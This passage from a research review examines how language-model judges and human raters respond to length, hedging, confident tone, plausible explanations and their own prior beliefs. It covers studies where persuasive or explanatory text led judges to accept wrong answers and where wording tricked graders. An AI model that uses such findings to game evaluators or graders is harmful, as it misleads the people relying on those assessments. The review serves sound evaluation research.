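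The correlation is strongly positive if the length difference changes sign when the replies swap places, because the two runs then show the same relationship. If the difference keeps its original sign while the verdict is still recorded by position, the two runs cancel out. The correlation is then close to zero for any judge that picks the same reply in both orders, however strongly it favors long replies. Most of the chance variation cancels too, which would explain why the published values are so small.

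Norman and colleagues' definition does not specify the sign of the length difference in the swapped run. They also calculate position bias from the same paired runs, and that measure requires verdicts recorded by position. The mistake is therefore plausible but not proven. They plan to release every verdict with its presentation order, so other researchers will be able to recalculate the correlations.

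### Reconciling the correlations with the padding experiments

Newer models alone cannot explain the conflict with the experiments, because all five judges that Soumik tested on padded answers are among the 21. Llama 3.3-70B, for example, had a signed bias score of +0.44 for padding but a correlation of only 0.0011 on MT-Bench.

If the correlations are correct, the difference in materials probably isn't enough to explain the conflict. Soumik's padded answers were meant to match the originals in quality, whereas many MT-Bench replies differ in quality. A judge may use length only to break ties, which would weaken the correlation on MT-Bench. But Norman and colleagues describe the benchmark's human labels as balanced between the first reply, the second reply and a tie, so people considered about a third of the pairs equal. Suppose Llama 3.3-70B had a net preference of +0.44 for the longer reply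 in those pairs and none in the rest. With each reply counted only as longer or shorter, the correlation over all pairs would be about 0.15. Real ties probably involve smaller gaps in length than Soumik's pairs, but even a tenth of that effect would exceed every value in the study.

The correlation will also understate the judges' preference if they like moderate extra length but not extreme length, as GPT-4 seemed to in the Indian languages. Pearson's correlation measures a straight-line relationship, and a few very long replies can have a large influence on it. The longer MT-Bench replies may also tend to be worse, which would offset the judges' liking for length, but the two effects would have to balance almost perfectly for all 21 judges to produce these figures.

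The instructions also differed. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. In Soumik's experiment, step-by-step analysis increased the preference for padding, but three of the five judges preferred padded answers even under the plain prompt.

A calculation error is the simplest explanation, and until someone checks for it, the correlations are weak evidence that length bias has faded. Soumik tested none of the models from 2026, so they may still have improved. A better analysis of the MT-Bench data would compare how often each judge and the human raters chose the longer reply, with a separate comparison for pairs that people considered equal.

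### Stories, hedges and emotions in human ratings

The evidence on other cues comes from actual arguments, but the ratings are from people, not language models. In *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025) used regression on two datasets to estimate how much a rating changes on average when a feature of the text increases by one unit.

IBM ArgQ has about 5,300 arguments of at most 36 words, written at debate events. For each argument, 15 to 17 annotators said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech, and the score is the share who said yes. Cornell CMV has 11,567 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Only the author of the original post rates the comments, by marking those that changed their mind. The IBM score is closer to a measure of argument strength,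 although style can influence it too, while the CMV rating measures persuasion.

Trained classifiers estimated the probability that a text contained a story or a particular emotion. Hedges were counted using a word list and some grammatical rules. The table shows the results for one feature at a time.

| Feature | IBM ArgQ: change in score (0 to 1) | IBM ArgQ: variance explained | Cornell CMV: odds ratio | Cornell CMV: pseudo-r² |
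|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | −0.182 | 0.47% | 1.148 | 0.04% |
| Each additional hedge | −0.011 | 0.27% | 1.030 | 1.06% |
| Guilt or shame | −0.139 | 0.97% | 0.640 | 0.05% |
| Disgust | −0.031 | 0.22% | 0.751 | 0.10% |
| Fear | +0.056 | 0.26% | 1.307 | 0.03% |
| Joy | +0.173 | 0.65% | 1.397 (not significant) | 0.01% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature is associated with higher odds of changing the author's mind. Pseudo-r² is a rough equivalent of variance explained for yes/no outcomes, and it is not directly comparable with the IBM percentages. Even the best combinations of features explained only 3.96% of the variance in IBM ArgQ and had a pseudo-r² of only 1.36% in Cornell CMV.

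A feature that explains little of the variance in ratings may still have a large effect when it is changed. In IBM ArgQ, an argument that clearly contains a story scores about 18 points lower out of 100 than one that clearly does not. Storytelling explains less than half a percent of the variance because the classifier found stories in only 45 of the arguments. Correlational studies can therefore report tiny effects for a cue that would matter a great deal if writers used it more often.

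Storytelling lowered the ratings in IBM ArgQ and raised them in Cornell CMV. Quensel and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since personal experience can persuade on a discussion forum but looks out of place in a formal debate. The debate organizers had also asked participants to keep their arguments impersonal, so the few who told a story were ignoring the instructions and may have been weaker writers in other ways. The negative effect is also not very stable. When Quensel and colleagues added combinations of features to the IBM model, the coefficient for storytelling in arguments without hedges became positive.

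Hedges show the same reversal, but length may explain it. Each additional hedge in a Reddit comment is associated with 3% higher odds of success, but longer comments have room for both more hedges and more reasons. When Quensel and colleagues instead measured hedges as a proportion of all words, each additional percentage point was associated with about 2% lower odds. The positive effect in the table is therefore poor evidence that sounding unsure helps to persuade. In the IBM arguments, which are all short, both measures of hedging were associated with lower scores.

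The results for emotions depended less on the dataset. Disgust and guilt/shame were associated with lower ratings in both datasets, and fear with higher ratings. Quensel and colleagues suggest that the first two often appear in attacks on an opponent, while fear appeals to concerns that readers share. One Reddit comment labelled with both disgust and guilt/shame calls the other person's thinking "very dumb". Readers may have objected to the insult more than to the emotion.

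### Fluent speeches and lost debates

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) includes ratings of the same unaltered arguments by people and language models. The arguments are 631 opening speeches for debates, averaging about 600 words. Some came from expert human debaters and others from automated systems, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5, and Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 judge models rate the speeches on the same scale.

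Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges that agreed best with people, gave the GPT-2 speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. It gave the expert debaters' speeches about 4, as people did. Other strong judges showed a similar pattern, so these models gave lower ratings than people did, at least to long speeches with poor arguments. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 speeches may flow better than speeches assembled from separate human arguments, but have weaker content. If the judges had mainly rewarded fluency, they should have rated the GPT-2 speeches fairly well.

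By contrast, five of the best judges all rated newer machine-written speeches, by GPT-4.1, above those of the expert debaters. Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that style contributed, because the GPT-4.1 speeches have clear paragraphs, three distinct arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches are transcripts of recordings. The arguments may also have been better. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, and a single score for the whole speech cannot separate its organization from the strength of its reasons.

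*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* tries to separate the two by ranking the same debaters twice. Thirteen students and nine set-ups built on three language models held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Some set-ups used a model on its own, some divided the work among several copies, and some could also search a database of political arguments.

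For the subjective ranking, crowdworkers read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students. The "logical" ranking used the outcomes of the debates under formal rules, in which a debater lost by withdrawing their opening claim or conceding the opponent's. A student came first, and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its table lists five). GPT-4o with several copies and the database fell from 1st in the subjective ranking to 13th in the logical one, and the corresponding version of Grok 3 fell from 2nd to 14th. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 38% of all pairs of debaters, compared with about half expected if the rankings were unrelated.

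The paper concludes that polished language makes models seem more persuasive than their logic justifies. The subjective ranking partly supports this, since people found the models' text more persuasive, but it doesn't identify which features they liked. The logical ranking is weaker evidence because each language model, rather than a neutral judge, decided whether it had made a concession that ended the debate. A model that concedes readily would therefore lose more often than one that rarely concedes, even with the same arguments. The students' places in this ranking are also uncertain, because each student took part in only about five or six debates and the paper reports no significance tests. A separate judge applying the same rules to all the transcripts could show how many of the models' defeats were due to bad arguments and how many to conceding readily.

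## Contests between style, truth and the judge's own beliefs

A preference for confident or polished text is most harmful when that text is wrong. Judges with a reference answer can largely avoid it. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, GPT-4o-mini chose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged correct one only twice in 1,280 pairs. Most arguments have no reference answer, so the judge has to rely on the texts and on what it already believes.

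### A plain truth against a confident falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had a language model choose between a neutral true text and a forceful false one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One copy of the model was given the correct answer and explained it concisely and neutrally. A second copy was told to defend a false answer in confident, emotional language and admit no doubt. A third copy read both texts in random order, chose the one it judged correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Both texts had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. Agarwal and Khanna tested five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

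The *override rate* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also calculated a version that gives more weight to verdicts the judge was sure of:

Confidence-weighted override rate = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

Confidence was calculated by multiplying the judge's own rating, as a fraction of 5, by the probability the model assigned to the likelier of the two answers. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

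Suppose a judge decides five questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 4.0, and gets two wrong. Its plain override rate is 40%. If the errors were at confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the weighted rate is 1.4 / 4.0 = 35%. If both were at 0.9, it is 1.8 / 4.0 = 45%.

The weighted rate therefore exceeds the plain one only if the judge is more confident in its errors than in its correct verdicts. Agarwal and Khanna take the weighted rate to show how confident a judge is in its errors, but halving all five confidences would leave both results unchanged. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a debate judge, and the weighted rate could miss that kind of overconfidence.

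Agarwal and Khanna plot their results without printing the values, but they describe the following patterns.

| Judge model | Weighted override rate as the word limit rises | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Lowest around 90–120 words, higher again at 300 | Falls as texts get longer |
| Mistral 7B | Lowest around 90–120 words, then climbs | Similar to its confidence when right |
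| Granite 3.2 8B | Lowest around 90–120 words, higher again at 300 | Similar to its confidence when right |
| Phi-4 14B | Stays fairly low and steady after 120 words | Its own ratings stay fairly high |
| Qwen 14B | Dips around 90–120 words | Falls as texts get longer |

Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short texts give the judge too little detail to recognize the truth, while long ones overwhelm it with emotional language. Another possible explanation is length. The word limit was only a maximum, and the neutral writer was prompted to be concise, so with a 300-word limit the false text may have been much longer than the neutral one.

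The false text was always the confident and emotional one, so the experiment can't show which cue misled the judges, or whether style mattered at all. TruthfulQA's false answers are ones that language models tend to repeat, and a judge might have picked them in any wording. For example, one question asks for a historic Spanish football club whose name starts with "Real" and which wore white and black and helped found the national league. The correct answer is Real Unión, and a judge that chooses Real Madrid may not know that. However, most of the judges had higher weighted rates on ordinary questions than on the ones TruthfulQA labels as adversarial, which would be unexpected if they erred only on tricky questions.

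A clearer test would have each writer defend the true answer half the time. If the judge picked the forceful text more often whether that text defended the true answer or the false one, style would be responsible. If the judge picked the false answer just as often when both texts were neutral as when one was forceful, the cause would be its own mistaken belief.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

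Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the comparison that Agarwal and Khanna lack. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, they showed judges the same answer with and without a supporting text. The judges, 14 multimodal models that can process images as well as text, assessed short answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often cause models to make mistakes. The judges had no reference answer but could check each answer against the image.

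The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The judge saw each answer either alone or with one of three supporting texts: a plain explanation, the reasoning a model had produced while answering, or a version of that reasoning written to persuade. These texts were about 80 to 100 words long. The judge chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the top two as acceptance.

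A judge that accepts more wrong answers after reading an explanation may have become readier to call any answer correct, or it may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method used in psychology, separates these two changes. The *criterion*, *c*, measures how reluctant the judge is to accept an answer. *Discriminability*, *d*′, measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. If *W* is the share of wrong answers it rejects and *R* the share of right answers it rejects, then

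*d*′ = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*) and *c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Without explanations, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 20.7% of right ones, which gives *d*′ = 0.58 and *c* = −0.53. With plain explanations, it rejected 17.7% of wrong answers and 4.8% of right ones, so *d*′ rose slightly to 0.74 and *c* fell to −1.30. The model accepted both kinds of answer more often, including 82% of wrong ones instead of 59%, but it was no worse at telling them apart.

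The table shows the effect of plain explanations on seven of the judges and the average for all 14.

| Judge model | Wrong answers rejected: no explanation → plain | Right answers rejected: no explanation → plain | Change in criterion | Change in discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% → 67.7% | 9.5% → 10.7% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% → 33.0% | 6.1% → 7.1% | −0.06 | −0.28 |
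| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 27.1% | 9.5% → 8.3% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% → 38.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% → 26.0% | 27.4% → 9.5% | −0.60 | +0.22 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% → 10.4% | 19.0% → 4.8% | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% → 30.2% | 33.3% → 17.9% | −0.39 | +0.21 |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4% → 29.7% | 23.3% → 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |

The criterion moved towards acceptance for 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in discriminability was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest loss is possible. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, reflecting little of the shift in criterion, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

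The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which explanations hardly affected, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, explanations did mislead GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate set of questions about objects in pictures.

On average, the persuasive wording reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than plain explanations did (12.7). Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and had three language models rate how much rhetoric each one added, but the ratings had no correlation with the size of the effect. In one of the two sets of persuasive texts, appeals to positive emotion had the smallest effect (9.1 points), and appeals to negative emotion lowered rejection by 13.5 points, about as much as a plain explanation.

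Fluent text alone did not make the judges more likely to accept an answer either. An empty explanation, with phrases about relevant visual elements but nothing specific to the question, made them slightly less willing to accept an answer (a change in criterion of +0.08). When the explanation belonged to a different question, they rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of right ones. The judges were therefore responding to reasons that supported the answer. At least some of the reasons supporting a wrong answer had to be faulty, so the judges' error was failing to check the content rather than favouring a surface cue.

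Plausible explanations could overturn even confident judgments. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted that answer 36 to 39% of the time after reading a plausible explanation, but only 10% of the time after an empty one. Persuasive explanations had less effect when the judges were more likely to know the right answer. On a set of 70 easier questions, which the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy on their own, these explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. In the main set, where the judges' own accuracy was 52.1%, the rate fell from 42.4% to 29.9%.

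Cai and colleagues set the judge models' built-in reasoning to its lowest level, and more reasoning might have reduced the effect of explanations on their ratings. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the judges had to reason before giving a verdict. The effect was larger when the answer and explanation formed a single response, as the conclusion and reasons do in most arguments. In that format, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment.

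Results from text-only tasks also suggest that style can affect ratings even when a judge could in principle check the answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording can raise judge models' scores for incorrect mathematics.

### When belief overrides the text

A judge model's knowledge of the correct answer makes it harder to mislead, but can also make it disregard information it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to mark answers by the reference alone. On science questions, randomly swapping the references reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at this task from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference.

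The judges had understood the instructions. When the replacement matched what a judge already believed, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, even though the original benchmark counted that belief as wrong.

Belief has a similar effect on ratings of persuasiveness. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, collected 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, some subjective and others harmful or false. They also wrote 2,947 minimal pairs (sentences that differ only in the social group they mention). They asked 15 models, mostly small open-weight ones, to rate persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

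The simplest test used a single sentence that gave no reasons. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. It gave the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can" a 6 and praised its "reliance on evidence", although the sentence contains none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

On a scale from 1 to 7, every model rated the negations of harmful and false claims higher than the claims themselves. For harmful claims under the first of four prompts, the average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with GPT-4o-mini at 1.57. The largest gap was 3.4 points, for false claims rated by Tulu-3-8B.

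These gaps compare two bare sentences. Zahraei and colleagues also report that models rated bare sentences they agreed with above well-made arguments for the opposite view. The models typically gave the bare sentences 6 or 7 and the opposing arguments 1 or 2, even when the prompt told them to judge only the rhetoric. None of the four prompts removed the bias on harmful and false claims, and in 35 to 43% of conditions an instruction to ignore agreement made it worse.

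These scores are wrong as ratings of argument strength, because a sentence without reasons gives its conclusion no support. They are somewhat easier to defend as ratings of persuasiveness, since people accept a true statement more readily than a dangerous false one. But truth can't explain every difference in score. Gemma-2-9B gave 7 points to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property and 1 point to the same statement about white people.

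Zahraei and colleagues then tested whether changing a model's beliefs would change its ratings. They trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Dr. Soriel Anvik, an invented person. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its scores for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most extreme examples, and the average changes were between about 1 and 1.7 points. Beliefs learned in training can therefore change the ratings, but the model may still have been rating arguments by whether it believed they were true, which would produce the same results.

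The written explanations suggest that judges often detect missing reasons but don't lower the score for them. Zahraei and colleagues examined cases where a bare sentence received at least 5 points. In 88% of them, the model acknowledged the lack of evidence but still gave a high score, for example because the sentence stated a "generally accepted truth". In 11%, the model referred vaguely to scientific consensus, and in 1% it invented a specific source.

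The bias also appeared in longer texts. Seven models scored essays and debate speeches that had the same structure but argued for different conclusions. GPT-4o-mini scored well-written essays 2.76 points lower when they defended a harmful stereotype, while Llama-3.1-8B scored them only 0.24 points lower. In the debates, GPT-4o-mini gave the speaker on the true side 2.05 points more. Some of the difference in essay scores may be fair in a rating of cogency, because an essay defending a stereotype usually has to rely on false premises.

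Tulu-3's developers published versions from several stages of training. The model's gap for false claims grew from 2.44 to 3.29 points during direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. It was 3.14 points after the final stage.

### Style effects beside belief effects

When a model has a firm view on a claim, agreement seems to matter much more than style. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, hedging a whole research paper lowered its average ratings by 0.07 to 0.94 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the judge. This drop can't be compared directly with a gap of 3.4 points on a seven-point scale, because the texts and questions were different. Zahraei and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison. If a bare sentence can outscore a well-made argument on the same scale, the model's belief has outweighed both the argument's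 style and its reasons.

The largest gaps came from harmful and false claims, which developers specifically train models to reject. A judge is unlikely to have such firm beliefs about local or evenly balanced questions, such as the speed limit on Mill Road, so belief should matter less there and style could have more influence.

A judge's beliefs also affect how to interpret experiments on style. Rewriting an argument keeps its conclusion the same, so the judge's opinion of the conclusion doesn't favour either version, but it can hide the effect of style. If a judge gives the minimum score of 1 to every argument that bleach cures COVID-19, hedging the argument can't lower its score further. Researchers could avoid this by choosing conclusions on which the judge is neutral, or by testing each rewrite on both sides of a question.

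Contests between truth and style have a similar weakness, because a judge that prefers a dull truth to an exciting falsehood may be unaffected by style or may just be choosing the text that matches its beliefs. The two explanations predict different behaviour on questions where the judge is wrong or has no opinion, which are the questions where people most need an independent assessment.

### Legal arguments without an agreed answer

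Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, chose questions on which experts disagree by using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty judge set-ups then read the facts and an argument for each side, and decided who should win.

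Each advocate argued for both sides across the cases, so if the arguments had no effect on a judge's decisions, every advocate would have won about half the time. This didn't happen with any of the judges. The strongest advocate won between 63% and over 90% of cases against the weakest, depending on the judge.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether content contributed to these wins by having an advocate compete against itself. One version had a summary of the parties' arguments in the real case, while the other had only the facts and the legal question. The table shows how often the version with the summary won.

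| Judge model | GPT-4o as advocate | GPT-5.1 as advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 54.4% |

The better-informed version won all eight match-ups. Both versions came from the same model and should have been similar in general style, so the result is evidence that the judges also respond to substance. The extra material helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1, which would make sense if GPT-4o was more likely to miss good arguments on its own.

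The effect is small, however, and only GPT-4o's result with DeepSeek-chat was significant by itself. Suttle and Lillis calculate that the probability of winning all eight match-ups by chance is 0.0039. This calculation treats the match-ups as independent, but if the four judges decided the same cases, as they did in the main experiment, one good set of arguments could have produced several of the wins. The summary may also have changed the arguments' length or organization, which the test did not control for.

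In the main experiment, giving all the advocates the original arguments did little to reduce the differences between them. The judges' average preference for the stronger advocates shrank in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never significantly. Better material alone therefore doesn't explain why some advocates won more often. Their remaining advantage could come from style, but also from clearer reasoning or a better choice of which point to emphasize. The strongest and weakest advocates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, made an average of 3.8 and 3.7 points per argument, so the number of points doesn't explain the difference between them.

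Suttle and Lillis also tested how easily an opposing argument could change a judge's initial decision. They had each model decide a case without any arguments, then showed it the facts again with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the other side. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and GPT-5.1 in 17%, all at their higher reasoning settings. DeepSeek-reasoner changed its decision in 74% and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on, in 93%. These cases have no agreed answer, so a change isn't necessarily an error, but a judge that accepts nearly any one-sided argument is not assessing its strength very carefully.

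A small style effect is not always a sign of good judgment, because a judge can also look resistant to persuasion when it can't tell good arguments from bad. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano had the weakest preference for the stronger advocates of all 20 set-ups. But it changed its decision in 82% of the one-sided trials, and reversing the order of the two arguments changed 58% of its verdicts.

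The result also depends on whether the conversation includes the model's earlier decision. When Suttle and Lillis included it and presented the opposing argument as the user's reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55% of trials instead of 11%, while GPT-5.1 did so in 11% instead of 17%. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's challenge to their answers when it contained detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. Casually worded objections also swayed the models more than formal critiques did, even when the objections gave no justification.

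Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, but neither graduate did. The models may have responded to features that the graduates considered unimportant, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

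## How human raters respond and what models learn from them

Judge models may have learned their reactions to style from people. Most chatbots are trained partly on human ratings, so if raters mark down hedged answers, the models may do the same when they act as judges. This explanation holds only if people rate this way, and the evidence on that looks contradictory. Annotators in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, the paper behind EMBER, graded hedged answers about as accurately as plain ones, but crowdworkers in an earlier experiment overlooked errors in confident-sounding texts.

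### Assertive answers and missed errors

That experiment comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Five chatbots summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions asked for one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; authoritative and persuasive; simply worded; or complex and technical. A fifth group of responses had no such instruction.

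Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 responses. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses with each kind of error, excluding refusals. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the request, such as a detail of the article to be summarized.

| Tone requested | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
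|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in the uncertain responses, but only about a tenth as many in the assertive ones. These are overall rates, so the two groups may have flagged different responses.

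The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 uncertain ones, a difference that could be due to chance. That difference accounts for most of the increase in the gap between researchers and crowdworkers. The rate at which crowdworkers found errors fell by about 5 points from uncertain to assertive responses, and nothing suggests that the assertive ones were more accurate.

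Crowdworkers missed most factual errors even without an instruction about tone. They were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of responses. At the median pay of over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes to check two responses for seven kinds of error.

Telling the chatbots to sound uncertain changed what they said as well as their tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining uncertain responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to check. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one chatbot told to sound uncertain said it knew little about the drink and described how to make ordinary gin. The crowdworkers may therefore have seemed vigilant partly because they had less to read.

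Complex language had no comparable effect on factual errors but, like assertiveness, it seemed to hide repetition. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex responses and 10.5% of the assertive ones, while the crowdworkers found it in only 3.2% and 1.2%.

A separate group of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with assertiveness probably overstates the appeal of a confident tone, because the question used to measure it was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" and a response could score highly by giving good reasons.

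Another part of the study suggests that raters' general impression of a response influences their specific judgments about it. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers marked these irrelevant responses as containing more factual errors and contradictions, even though neither depends on the request. The same effect could explain part of the high correlation between cogency and effectiveness that Wachsmuth and colleagues found in expert ratings of arguments.

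Raters also gave little weight to accuracy in their overall scores. In a regression on 900 responses, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. When crowdworkers had to check for specific errors before scoring, their overall scores followed those errors more closely. Asking raters to check an argument's reasons before scoring it might help in the same way.

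### Why EMBER's annotators were unaffected

The results most likely differ because only EMBER's annotators had a reference answer. They just had to check whether a short answer matched the reference, so they could ignore how confident the answer sounded. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to decide which claims looked doubtful enough to look up, and an assertive text raises less doubt.

But the experiments differed in other ways too. EMBER added a phrase to an existing answer, usually one with a single claim to verify. The hidden instructions in the other experiment produced new texts with many claims. EMBER's human check was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

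An experiment could isolate the effect of having a reference by using an assertive and a hedged version of each response, with identical claims. Half the responses would contain a planted error, and half the raters would have a reference. If the reference explains the conflict, tone should affect only the raters without one. Without the error-free responses, a rater who distrusts every hedged text would seem good at finding errors.

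Such a test would need more judgments than EMBER's check had. Suppose raters without a reference find 50% of the errors in hedged responses and 40% in assertive ones, while raters with a reference find 90% in both. Researchers would need about 525 independent judgments of faulty responses in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that tone affects the two groups differently.

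People who rate arguments are usually in the same position as the crowdworkers, so tone may influence their ratings more than EMBER's check suggests. However, neither experiment used arguments.

### Hedges, extra reasons and legibility in psychology

Psychologists have studied similar cues in persuasion, usually by measuring agreement or belief. They have found that a cue's effect depends on where it appears and who is reading.

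Britt, Durik and colleagues (2008) argue in *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments* that hedges on data can make an argument less persuasive, and so can colloquial hedges on interpretations of data. In the Mill Road argument, "I believe" before the stopping distance is a hedge on data, while "I guess that makes the road dangerous" would be a colloquial hedge on an interpretation. Their conclusion does not cover more formal hedges on interpretations, such as "these figures suggest". An experiment that hedges every sentence mixes these different kinds of hedge.

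Researchers quoted by SmartCompany, a business news site, found that speakers seemed more confident when their hedges implied a higher likelihood, and that listeners were then more likely to follow their suggestions. A speaker who says "almost certainly" should therefore be more persuasive than one who says "it feels like it could be". The choice of hedge mattered less when the speaker was less relevant to the subject.

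A longer text can persuade people just by giving more reasons, but mainly when they have little at stake. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave people three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all strong or all weak. People agreed more after reading nine arguments, whatever their quality, when the proposal would not affect them. When it would affect them, more strong arguments increased agreement and more weak ones reduced it. Paid annotators comparing chatbot replies are probably closer to the people the proposal would not affect.

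In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance. The effect should weaken for facts that readers already know.

This experiment changed the legibility of single statements, so it is only indirect evidence about polished arguments. Its mechanism also can't apply to a language model that receives plain text, because the input doesn't include the colour of the letters. If judge models rate fluent prose higher, the cause must be something else, such as the texts and ratings they learned from.

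### Hedges in preference data

Human ratings usually enter a chatbot's training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which of two responses annotators will choose. Its scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, where a response with score R has strength γ = e^R. A lead of 1 point over the other response therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points to 95%.

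*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined hedges and boosters in the datasets behind an open reward model from the open chatbot project OpenAssistant. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to boosted ones. Annotators therefore mildly penalized hedging but did not favor explicit claims of certainty over plain text.

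These are correlations in unaltered text. Writers and chatbots tend to hedge when they know less, so annotators may have rejected the hedged responses for other faults. One of the four datasets is synthetic, according to its title, and may be weak evidence of human taste.

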